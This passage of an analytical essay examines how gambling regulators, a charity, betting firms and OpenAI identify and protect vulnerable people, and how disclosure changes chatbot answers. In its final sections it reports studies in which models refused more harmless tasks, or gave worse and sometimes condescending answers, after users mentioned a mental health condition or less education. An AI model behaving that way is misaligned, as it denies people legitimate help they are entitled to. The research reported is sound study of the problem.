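Suppose Colin takes home the equivalent of €2,100 a month. Norway's cap would let him lose 81% of that, and Sweden's would have let him deposit nearly all of it, about €2,040 a month, with one company. Both caps could stop someone from losing a house in a weekend, but Colin would be unable to pay his rent long before he reached either.

If a regulator thinks nobody should lose more than 10% of their take-home pay, Colin's limit should be €210 a month, and the limit for a customer who takes home €6,000 should be €600. A common cap of €600 would let Colin lose 29% of his pay. A common cap of €210 would stop the other customer from spending money he can easily spare, and might give him a reason to try an unlicensed site.

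Lower limits for young adults are an attempt to solve this problem without asking people about their finances. Norsk Tipping justified its lower limits partly by arguing that young people are "generally more financially vulnerable" (Gaming Intelligence). But age is a crude substitute for income. Colin is 43, so he gets the highest limit in both Norway and Britain, while a well-paid 23-year-old gets a lower one.

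To do better, a regulator has to find out what each customer can afford, so universal limits tend to lead back to individual financial checks, which Britain has begun to introduce. A low universal limit would at least reduce the number of checks, because only customers who wanted to exceed it would have to show they could afford to. Colin's debts would probably prevent him from raising his limit.

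### Britain's Warm Home Discount

The Warm Home Discount takes £150 off a household's electricity bill for the year. Including more people in it causes much less difficulty than restricting more people would, because it gives them money.

Until 2025/26, most working-age households in England and Wales could get the Warm Home Discount rebate only if they received a qualifying means-tested benefit, which is for people on low incomes, and lived in a home that the government classed as expensive to heat. In 2025/26, the government dropped the requirement about the home. *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that 5.52 million households in Great Britain received the rebate that year, 2.29 million more than the year before. These totals exclude households in Scotland that apply to their supplier, which numbered about 186,000 in 2024/25.

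The new rule almost certainly caused the increase. In the group it applied to, the number of recipients doubled from 2.27 million to 4.53 million. Among pensioners on the lowest incomes, who had never had to pass the heating test, the number rose by only about 3%.

The old test had mainly excluded people in flats and in small or newer homes. Households in flats went from one of the lowest rates of receipt to one of the highest, and a quarter of them now get the rebate. Among tenure types, receipt rose most in social housing, where nearly half of households get it.

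Whether the old rule was wrong to exclude these people depends on what the discount is for. If it is meant to help poor households pay for energy, the rule wrongly excluded many of them, since some families can't afford to heat even a small flat. If it is meant for people in cold, draughty homes, some of the new recipients need it less than the old ones did. The statistics count payments and don't show whether anyone's home became warmer.

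The wider rule cost an extra £344.2 million in rebates, bringing the total to £827.6 million. Energy suppliers fund the scheme and can pass the cost on to their customers. Spread evenly over all 29.7 million households in Great Britain, the extra cost would be about £12 each. Poor households that don't receive a qualifying benefit would also pay more, without getting the £150.

The discount is a group default, but it still depends on data about individuals. The government matches its benefit records with energy suppliers' customer records, and 96% of recipients got the rebate this way without applying. The matching is not covert inference, because the scheme's regulations set out who qualifies, the government publishes the rules, and eligibility depends on a benefit that the household knows it receives. People whom the matching misses can ring a helpline, and 224,000 households received the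 rebate after doing so.

It also has the weaknesses of self-declaration, because most people have to claim a benefit before the government can find them in its records. Someone too ill or ashamed to claim misses both the benefit and the discount. Only 10% of rural households in England and Wales receive the discount, compared with 22% of urban ones, mainly because fewer rural households qualify for the benefits.

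### When a common rule can replace individual assessment

The government could drop the heating test because helping a household that doesn't need it costs £150 and restricts nobody. A gambling limit that is too low for someone takes away a choice, and they may go to an unlicensed site instead. Rules that apply to everyone are therefore easier to justify for help than for restrictions, provided that someone is willing to pay for helping people who don't need it.

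A restriction has to apply across all the companies a person uses. Norway's cap covers all of Norsk Tipping's games, whereas a Swedish gambler could reach the limit on one site and start again on another. Applying a limit across companies requires a shared record of what each customer has deposited or lost. Such a record is intrusive, but adding up deposits involves far less guesswork than inferring from late-night gambling whether someone is addicted.

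The rule also needs a maximum that customers can't set for themselves. Without one, limits can be as high as YourPlay's A$1 million. An exception can also weaken a limit for the people it was meant to restrain, as Rikstoto's winnings option shows.

Even a well-designed rule can replace individual assessment only if the same limit suits people with very different incomes. Rules about the product itself are most likely to meet this condition. For example, a slower slot machine protects Colin without anyone knowing what he earns.

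## Silent classification in use: gamblers, teenagers and people in distress

When one limit can't suit everyone, a company may try to infer who needs more protection. Betting companies in Britain and Sweden already score their customers for risk, and OpenAI has begun to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 or in distress. A charity's earlier attempt to identify such people lasted nine days.

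### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone who signed up received an email when a person they followed tweeted a phrase such as "help me" or "need someone to talk to". The email linked to the tweet and to advice on offering support. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and nobody told them. According to the digital-rights group EDRi, they could avoid being monitored only by sending the charity a direct message or making all their tweets private, and they had to know about Radar before they could do either.

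Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for support. They feared that users would censor themselves, making the site less useful to anyone who was struggling. A petition quoted in BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to target people when they were at a low point. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015.

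The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have been lawful. Its letter to Samaritans, reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), mentions media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. That figure is not a proper validation, but the charity's own testing was also weak because most of the testers had some connection to the project. Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The regulator replied that an email from a respected charity carries weight that the original tweet did not. It also understood that nobody had complained of actual damage.

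### Scoring gamblers for markers of harm

Betting companies can use far more than a list of phrases, because they record every deposit and bet. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a British system of nine "markers of harm", which grew out of meetings between five large companies. The markers include late-night gambling, failed deposits and more frequent deposits. Some are based on the customer's own history, such as a deposit 2.5 times their six-month average, while others are fixed thresholds, such as 20 deposits in 28 days.

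Each marker scores from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or 9 puts the customer in level 1, 10 to 14 in level 2 and 15 or more in level 3. Each level triggers a type of response. The maximum total is 27, the same as for the survey score for problem gambling, but the two scales measure different things.

Colin might score 3 for late nights, 3 for rising deposits and 2 for a failed card payment, for a total of 8, just enough for level 1. The nurse might score only 3, for late nights, so the company would take no action. A rule based on late nights alone would wrongly flag her, and adding up several markers avoids that mistake. But a customer with two severe signs and no others would score only 6, too low for level 1.

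Gambling companies classify risk differently, so the same customer could count as high-risk on one site and not on another. *What do they say they are doing?*, a study of 52 Swedish gambling companies' duty-of-care plans, found that most used three or four levels of risk and some defined risk inconsistently. Fifteen companies described tracking systems of their own, and seventeen listed suicide as a sign of risk.

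The scoring now produces a large number of messages. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports 5.2 million "customer interactions" by Britain's largest online gambling companies between January and March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. Most were automated, and direct contacts by staff fell by 9%.

### How often the scores are right

To test a classifier, researchers need a separate way to know who has a gambling problem. Many studies have used self-exclusion. Auer and Griffiths consider it a poor substitute, because many problem gamblers never self-exclude and many people who self-exclude don't have a gambling problem. In one study they cite, just over half of the customers who closed their accounts for six months had opened them within the previous week.

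Predicting self-exclusion is also partly circular. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* found that frequent earlier use of limits and exclusions was one of the factors associated with future self-exclusion. A model that relies on this will be good at finding people who have already asked for protection, and these people need silent detection least.

A better method is to ask customers the nine survey questions and test whether their account data predict the answers. *Using Machine Learning to Retrospectively Predict Self-Reported Gambling Problems in Quebec (2023)* did this with 9,145 users of a state-owned site. Given a randomly chosen high-risk customer and a randomly chosen other customer, the best model would rank the high-risk one higher about 83% of the time. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many of the people a company flagged would have a gambling problem.

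In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues studied 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Their models found 65% to 76% of the high-risk customers and correctly classified 71% to 84% of the rest as not high-risk. Only 33% to 50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk. That share could be lower among ordinary customers if problems are rarer among them than among people who answer gambling surveys. Heirene and colleagues recommend using the scores to guide proportionate support and not to label anyone a problem gambler.

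Their result on two survey questions is the most useful for a company deciding whether to ask or infer. The table uses the Québec study's measure, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information in the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Account data only | 0.752 |
| Account data and number of betting accounts held | 0.758 |
| Account data and satisfaction with gambling | 0.837 |
| Account data and both answers | 0.850 |

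Six months of account data worked about as well as 30 days of it. So a company would gain much more by asking customers how satisfied they are with their gambling than by collecting another five months of data. A customer can answer that question without calling herself vulnerable, though she might be less frank if she thought the company would restrict her account.

Gamblers seem willing to accept imperfect software. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, showed 107 Canadians charts of 36 hypothetical detection tools. On average, participants wanted a tool to catch at least 74% of people with problems and clear at least 69% of the others before anyone used it. They also considered a tool less fair if it worked less well for older or younger people. The Australian models come close to this standard.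 The charts deliberately left out how common gambling problems are. If one customer in 20 had a problem and a tool just met both minimums, only about one in nine of the customers it flagged would have a problem. Participants might have been stricter if they had seen this.

### Whether contact changes behaviour

A correct flag helps only if the company does something useful with it. The best evidence comes from Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian state gambling company, which has phoned and written to its heaviest spenders since 2015. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* describes a trial in which Jonsson and colleagues sorted customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending into 1,003 matched groups of three. They randomly assigned one member of each group to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact. They measured "theoretical loss", the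 amount a customer's bets would lose on average, setting luck aside.

| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The phone call had a larger effect than most of the prompts and messages in other gambling trials, and the effect lasted. People who got a call were also more likely to lower their loss limits. However, the year-long chart in *Reaching Out to Big Losers* covers only 596 of the groups because it leaves out cases in which the contact did not go to plan, and people who take such a call may be more willing than others to cut down. The trial also measured only gambling with Norsk Tipping, so people may have moved some of their spending to foreign sites.

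A Swedish study offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 high-risk customers who completed a call with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. In the next four weeks, 10% of those who completed a call set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of those who didn't answer, and 11% self-excluded, compared with 8%. The study left out 241 customers who answered but didn't want to talk. They were probably among the least willing to change, so leaving them out makes the calls look more effective than they were.

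These customers had not asked for a call, and most would probably not have set a limit in those weeks without one. That is a strong argument for looking for people at risk, but a weaker one for doing so covertly. Both companies chose whom to call mainly by how much money customers had spent or lost, so neither needed an elaborate score. The Swedish staff were also open about what they knew. They asked permission to talk, asked customers how much they thought they had lost, and then offered to tell them the true figure. British companies, by contrast, are moving towards more automated messages and fewer conversations.

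### Sharing flags through GamProtect

A company's score covers only its own site. In 2020 the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, challenged the industry to build a "single customer view" of each person's gambling across companies, because online gamblers had three accounts on average (*An update on the Single Customer View industry challenge*, 2021). The view was meant for customers like Colin, who might spread his betting over four companies.

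The resulting scheme, GamProtect, is much narrower. As Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* (2026) explains, the process starts when a company closes an account on health grounds, for instance because the customer has said he is addicted or in treatment. The company sends the scheme the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number, along with an identifier and a flag. Other members search their customers for the same person and close any matching account. Members don't share betting records.

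GamProtect therefore mostly shares a gambler's own declaration of a problem rather than inferring one. If Colin told one member company that he was addicted, he wouldn't have to repeat it to the others, but if he told nobody and each company saw only a quarter of his losses, GamProtect would not add up the losses.

Most people on the scheme have accounts with more than one company. By September 2024 companies had flagged 5,527 customers, 88% of whom were matched by at least one other member. According to the Gambling Commission's *GamProtect*, the total had reached 12,778 by March 2026, about 2% of the number of people with an active Gamstop exclusion. The Commission holds no figures on how often the scheme has stopped someone from gambling, and it would not say whether it has records of failures.

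A customer who mentions an addiction to one company in the hope of a short break may be subject to matching for longer than he wanted. Matching lasts five years at first and can run for up to 35, followed by seven years in an archive. Unlike someone who joins Gamstop, he does not choose the term. If gamblers came to expect this, some might not disclose an addiction.

### Checking credit records

Britain's financial risk assessments will add information that betting accounts don't contain. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, sets out the Gambling Commission's decision to introduce them in stages. At first, the largest companies will check customers aged 25 or over who make net deposits of more than £5,000 in 24 hours. Eventually the thresholds will fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower thresholds for younger customers. As of July 2026, the Commission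 had not set a start date.

When a customer crosses a threshold, the company will ask a credit reference agency for an overall risk score and four facts: whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. The check does not affect the customer's credit rating. The Commission expects fewer than 3% of accounts to need one, and in the pilot about 97% of checks required nothing from the customer. The rules are public, but the individual checks are designed to be covert. Vixio's *UK Commission Says Risk Assessments Overwhelmingly Frictionless* describes the original goal as keeping 80% of the people checked unaware of it.

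The pilot did find people whom other methods miss. High-spending customers were two to four times as likely as other consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. Betting companies had not identified or supported all of them, and Rhodes warns that such customers may keep receiving bonus offers.

It is unclear whether the checks will help them. No company acted on a check during the pilot (Frudd, *Gambling Commission provides post-Pilot update on financial risk assessments*), so the pilot tested only whether companies could find these customers. Credit agencies can also disagree about the same person (Racing Post, *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot*). Rhodes thinks this is mostly because an agency has understated the person's difficulties.

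Colin's case shows how that could happen even with perfect records. He owes £9,000, but if he has made every minimum payment, he has no default or arrears to report. He could also deposit £2,900 every 90 days, more than half his take-home pay, without crossing the final threshold.

A simpler check is already in force for signs such as county court judgments (court orders to repay a debt). Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says* reports that the Gambling Commission had to remind companies that they need not freeze an account over a single judgment.

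### How ChatGPT estimates age

Children who claim to be adults are the clearest case of people who will not declare that they need protection. OpenAI began to look for them on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics users discuss. If OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for teenagers.

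Since August 2026 these accounts have had their own version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes into it automatically. This version restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks and steers them away from having it do their homework. A new estimate can move an adult into this version after months of ordinary use, even if he gave his date of birth when he joined.

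OpenAI's age estimation is less covert than Samaritans Radar. OpenAI has explained roughly how the system works, and it emails people when a new estimate changes their age category, which they can see in the settings. An adult classed as a teenager can also leave the classification in place, and might welcome it because teenagers' accounts carry no advertisements.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from paying adult customers who were placed in teen mode. Some objected strongly to the remedy, with one writing, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." Complaints can't show how common such errors are, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has good reason not to report the mistake.

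OpenAI admits that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates in either its launch announcement or its help page. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues reviewed the field in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (March 2026) and found no clear data on how well this kind of inference works. They doubt that behaviour can often separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. But they also see advantages in the method, which requires nothing of most users, is hard to fool because it draws on an account's whole history, and can detect when a child starts using an adult's account.

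### What it takes to correct a wrong guess

Suppose a 19-year-old student opens an account, gives her true date of birth and asks for help with coursework late at night. If OpenAI's system puts her in the teen version, repeating her date of birth won't change that. She has to verify her age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI would have needed only her date of birth if it had accepted her declaration. Instead, its system has analysed her behaviour, and she must also supply a selfie or identity document to correct its guess.

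The selfie may not be enough to show that someone is an adult either. Lueks and colleagues cite American government tests in 2024 in which even the best software for estimating age from faces was wrong by three to five years on average for teenagers. Such software could easily estimate a 19-year-old student's age as 17, and the student would then need a document.

Users have some safeguards. Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. People who dislike being profiled can therefore stop the predictions only by submitting a selfie or identity document, and OpenAI doesn't yet offer verification to every account.

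Some people may prefer showing a document to having their age guessed from their activity. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, two-thirds of adults were comfortable proving their age with official identification and 38% with a scan of their face or voice, but only 16% were comfortable with technology that tracks their activity to guess it. Lueks and colleagues mention a compromise in which a guess only prompts a more precise check. OpenAI's system is close to this, except that the restrictions start before the check.

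OpenAI could reduce the harm from mistakes by giving more of the protections to everyone. ChatGPT already reminds users of all ages to take breaks in long sessions. Most adults would probably lose little from a rule against encouraging emotional dependence, so OpenAI could apply it without knowing anyone's age. But many adults would object to restrictions on sexual roleplay.

### Routing messages about distress

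OpenAI was classifying adults' messages before it began to predict their ages. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) said that the company would soon send some conversations to a slower "reasoning" model if its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently.

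Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of conversations without telling them. The Decoder describes tests by a user named Lex in which harmless emotional messages and questions about ChatGPT's personality often went to a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Some people found this patronising. A user who had chosen a model for its warmth could mention a sad day and get an answer from a different model.

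Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. But a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. Turley also described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than the acute distress mentioned in the first announcement. In October OpenAI confirmed the rerouting again in a post about its mental health work. A label on each rerouted answer would have been more useful than either statement, because users could have objected immediately if the system had misclassified them.

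### Rare crises and false alarms

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first estimates of how often conversations show signs of a crisis, sorted into overlapping categories.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
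| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 1,500 in every million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a strong argument for detection. Few of these people, who may have told nobody but the chatbot, would stop to look for a safety setting. Many have in effect declared their distress already, and it would be indefensible for a system to ignore it because they had not filled in a form.

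But with cases this rare, if a classifier caught 90% of those 1,500 people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about seven in eight of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but doesn't say how many. The estimates in the table also depend on detecting these conversations, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

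A false alarm matters little if it only sends one message to a more careful model, but it matters more if users learn to avoid the subject, as Twitter users feared they would under Samaritans Radar. Nobody seems to have measured whether ChatGPT users avoid subjects for this reason.

Making the default model safer reduces the need to identify vulnerable users. In the same post, OpenAI reports that its updated default model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. Every user of that model gets the improvement, including people a classifier would miss. The figures measure how ChatGPT answers, not what happens to the person afterwards, and clinicians who rated its answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

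### Trusted Contact

A better answer can't bring anyone to the person's door. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, tries to do that for adults who ask for it in advance. If Colin wanted his sister to know when he was in danger, it would work like this:

1. He names her in his ChatGPT settings. He can choose only one person, who must be an adult.
2. She gets an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. Until she does, the feature is off.
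3. Months later, automated monitoring picks up something he has written about harming himself that suggests a serious risk.
4. ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister, encourages him to contact her himself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the risk may be serious, his sister gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking her to check on him. It contains no details or transcript of the chat.

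Colin chooses the response and the person, and he can change or remove her at any time. He can't choose the moment, which depends on the software and the reviewers. The arrangement resembles a psychiatric advance directive in this respect. Samaritans Radar, by contrast, let followers sign up without giving the person at risk a say.

The human review should remove many false alarms before they reach his sister, but it also means that strangers may read some of the most personal things he has written. It can't help with cases the software misses. An hour may also be too long in an emergency. OpenAI accepts that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

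Like Instagram's Take a Break, Trusted Contact helps only people who switch it on, and OpenAI's announcement gives no target for take-up. The most isolated users may also have no one they trust enough to name. OpenAI could use active choosing, asking every adult to name a contact or decline when they join. People who declined would still see the crisis helplines that ChatGPT already offers to anyone who seems to need them.

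## Experiments on language models: what changes when the user says so

If Colin told the chatbot about his debts and his gambling, it could take them into account without a classifier having to guess. Researchers have tested whether telling a chatbot such facts makes its answers safer, mostly with invented users. They write a profile of a person, send a model the same question with and without facts from that profile, and compare the answers. Another language model usually grades the answers, and it reads the whole profile even if the model that answered did not. Nobody acts on the advice, so the scores measure how suitable an answer looks for the person in the profile, not the advice's effects.

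### How much disclosure improves the answers

For the largest of these tests, reported in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and four other subjects, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each profile held up to ten facts, such as age, job, mental health and current emotion. In one scenario, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. In a sample of 350 cases, its scores closely matched human raters'.

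Across six models, the average score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it. Part of this gain is built into the scoring, since one of the three scores measures fit, and a model can't fit its answer to a situation it doesn't know. But fit probably doesn't explain all of the gain. The three scores rose by about 3.6 points in total, and to account for that alone, fit would have had to go from nearly the lowest possible score to the highest. The most useful facts were the user's emotional state, mental health and history of self-harm, which are also among the hardest to tell anyone.

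In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) looked separately at highly vulnerable people and limited the disclosure to what users might realistically say. Professionals in health care and finance invented clients at three levels of vulnerability. The clients at the highest level had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model graded the answers from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the answer's safeguards.

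Without any information about the user, the grader rated typical answers 5, or "safe". Given a highly vulnerable client's profile, it rated the same answers 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The researchers then added one, three or five facts to the questions. They chose these facts either by asking regular chatbot users what they would probably mention or by asking professionals what mattered most. With the added facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating given without a profile.

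| | Wu and colleagues, all users | Kempermann and colleagues, highly vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Facts disclosed | Up to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Score without disclosure | 2.79 | 3 |
| Score with disclosure | 4.00 | Almost 4 |
| Gain as a share of the scale | 30% | Less than 17% |

Both studies found that disclosure helps, and most of the difference in how much it helps probably comes from their designs. Wu and colleagues supplied more facts and scored responses on empathy and fit as well as safety. Only 0.4% of the Reddit profiles they screened had the required seven of ten facts, so people rarely volunteer that much in a single post. Kempermann and colleagues did not check their grader against human experts, so their exact scores are less reliable than the direction of their result.

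Users' choice of facts does not seem to be the main obstacle. Of the five facts they said they would mention, an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance were also among the professionals' five. Users may say less in practice than they predict in a survey, but even the professionals' choices left much of the gap open. A few facts may not be enough when someone's problems make one another worse.

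Both studies compared tailored answers with a chatbot's ordinary answers. Neither tested a protective default, meaning a generic answer written to be safe for the most vulnerable person likely to read it.

### Asking for what the answer depends on

Wu and colleagues also built an agent called RAISE that asks for facts instead of waiting for users to volunteer them. Before any user arrives, a search program tries different sequences of questions on sample problems and stores the ones that lead to the safest answers. When a real query comes in, the agent finds similar stored problems and uses their question sequences as a guide. After each user reply, it checks whether it has enough information to answer.

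The average score rose from 2.86 to 3.56 when models could keep asking questions until they judged that they had enough information, and to 3.77 when they also had the stored sequences. About three-quarters of the gain came from asking questions. The full agent asked an average of 2.7 questions. It helped some models much more than others, raising QwQ-32B from 3.13 to 4.55 but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model only from 2.64 to 3.07. A model therefore also has to be able to use the information it gathers.

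Asking was easy with the invented users, because their profiles supplied every fact the agent requested. Real users may lie, object or leave, especially if the first question is about self-harm. A question that is clearly relevant to the request should work better. Suppose Colin asks whether to take out a loan to pay off his two credit cards. The loan could save him interest if he has stopped overspending, but if he is still gambling, he could use the cleared cards for betting. The chatbot could ask whether anything is likely to make him borrow on the cards again.

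### When disclosure brings worse service

Telling a chatbot about oneself can also make its answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The right answers were the same for every user, but GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all got fewer misconception questions right when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude.

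Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it saw no biography. Some refusals were mocking or condescending. It answered questions on subjects such as anatomy, drugs and nuclear power for some users but not others. The biographies were mostly machine-written and somewhat exaggerated, so the effect might be weaker for real users.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) later found a related problem in newer models. The experiment gave models 176 tasks to carry out with software tools, in harmless and harmful versions. Some prompts included a short biography mentioning an office job and ordinary hobbies, and others included the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Several models refused more of the harmless tasks when the prompt included that sentence.

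| Share of harmless tasks refused | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus and Haiku, the ordinary biography caused more of the increase than the health condition did, so these models were partly reacting to personal details in general. The extra effect of the condition was modest and not always statistically significant. The harmless tasks were counterparts of malicious ones, so they may have looked more suspicious than everyday tasks. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

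The sentence also made most models refuse more of the harmful tasks. GPT-5.2 refused 59% of them, up from 53% with the ordinary biography. Yildirim leaves open whether the added refusals may be a protective response to users who seem at risk or may reflect a stereotype that people with mental illness are dangerous. Either way, a chatbot could refuse an ordinary task from a user who mentioned the condition to get more considerate help.

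This result shows that disclosure can still lead to worse service. The trait, the tasks and the measure of quality all differ from those behind the 2024 result, so it is not a replication and does not show whether newer models give less accurate answers to people with less education.

### Recognising distress and responding well

A chatbot's refusal can itself be dangerous for people who disclose suicidal thoughts. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals, describes a refusal as an experience with several stages. The stages include what the person expected beforehand, how the chatbot worded the refusal, whether it suggested other help, and what happened next.

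*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell a model that someone is in distress. The researchers gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some prompts labelled the post, for example as self-harm or as showing loneliness. Others contained a protocol, written with clinicians, on how to acknowledge distress, check whether the person is safe and suggest support. Another model looked for 29 possible faults in each answer, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving false information.

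Labels alone did not reliably help. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of answers with at least one fault rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing, but its share of faulty answers rose from 56% to 72%. Models that had detected the distress sometimes recommended irrelevant services or called for an excessive emergency response.

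The protocol worked much better. Without any label, it significantly reduced faulty answers in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Adding labels to the protocol made little further difference. The improvement may be overstated because the same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so the instructions may have matched the grading criteria. Still, a company that detects distress and passes only a label to its chatbot may achieve very little. It could instead give the chatbot the protocol in every conversation, with no separate classifier.

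Every post in the experiment expressed distress, so the experiment can't show how the protocol would affect users who aren't expressing distress. For example, a student who writes that an exam is killing her doesn't need a safety check. The protocol includes a gentler level for ordinary concerns, but someone would have to test whether models choose it at the right times.

### What a model can infer without being told

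Someone who avoids stating a fact may still reveal it. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude play 240 people based on profiles from an American health survey. Each simulated person was told to treat personal information as private and talked to a chatbot about feeling low. A separate model then read each transcript and tried to identify 21 facts about the person.

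It found evidence for about nine of the facts per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it correctly identified about seven facts, or a third of the profile. This figure includes facts that the simulated users stated outright as well as those that were inferred. These users revealed about as many facts as clients in real counselling transcripts, but different ones. Depression severity was evident in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of the real ones, so the study probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their age and sex.

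The model's first guess about mental health conditions was correct in 93% of conversations. It correctly judged whether distress was low, moderate or serious in only 62%, compared with a third for random guessing. The second judgement matters more for protecting someone, because a profile could record Colin's diagnosis accurately and still be wrong about how distressed he is now.

People are poor at preventing such inferences. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 American adults read short texts that each let a model infer one trait, such as the writer's job. They recognised the trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then named the trait and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One participant tried to hide that the writer was a taxi driver by changing "driving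 them around" to giving people "rides".

Those texts were synthetic comments in which the participants had no stake. Colin would find the task harder, because he has to describe his problem to get help with it. He might not even try if he wrongly believed that the law protects chatbot conversations as it does conversations with a therapist. Some of the 21 chatbot users interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) believed this.

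### Two proposals for limiting inference

Wang, Keedy and colleagues propose, but do not test, two features that would give users more control. A summary at the end of a conversation would list what the chatbot could infer about the user and separate it from what the user had said. An "inference-minimizing mode", which users could switch on for sensitive subjects, might stop the system from combining details across messages, limit the use of sensitive traits for personalisation, or give users more control over how long the company keeps the conversation.

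The summary would let Colin correct a mistake, but only after he had revealed everything. The company would also have to make the inferences in order to show them to him. Unless it then deleted them, it would have a profile of Colin created by a feature meant to protect his privacy.

Like other opt-in tools, the mode might attract few users. With it on, the chatbot could also miss a crisis that becomes apparent only over several messages. A company could reduce that risk by letting the chatbot use the whole current conversation but keep nothing afterwards.

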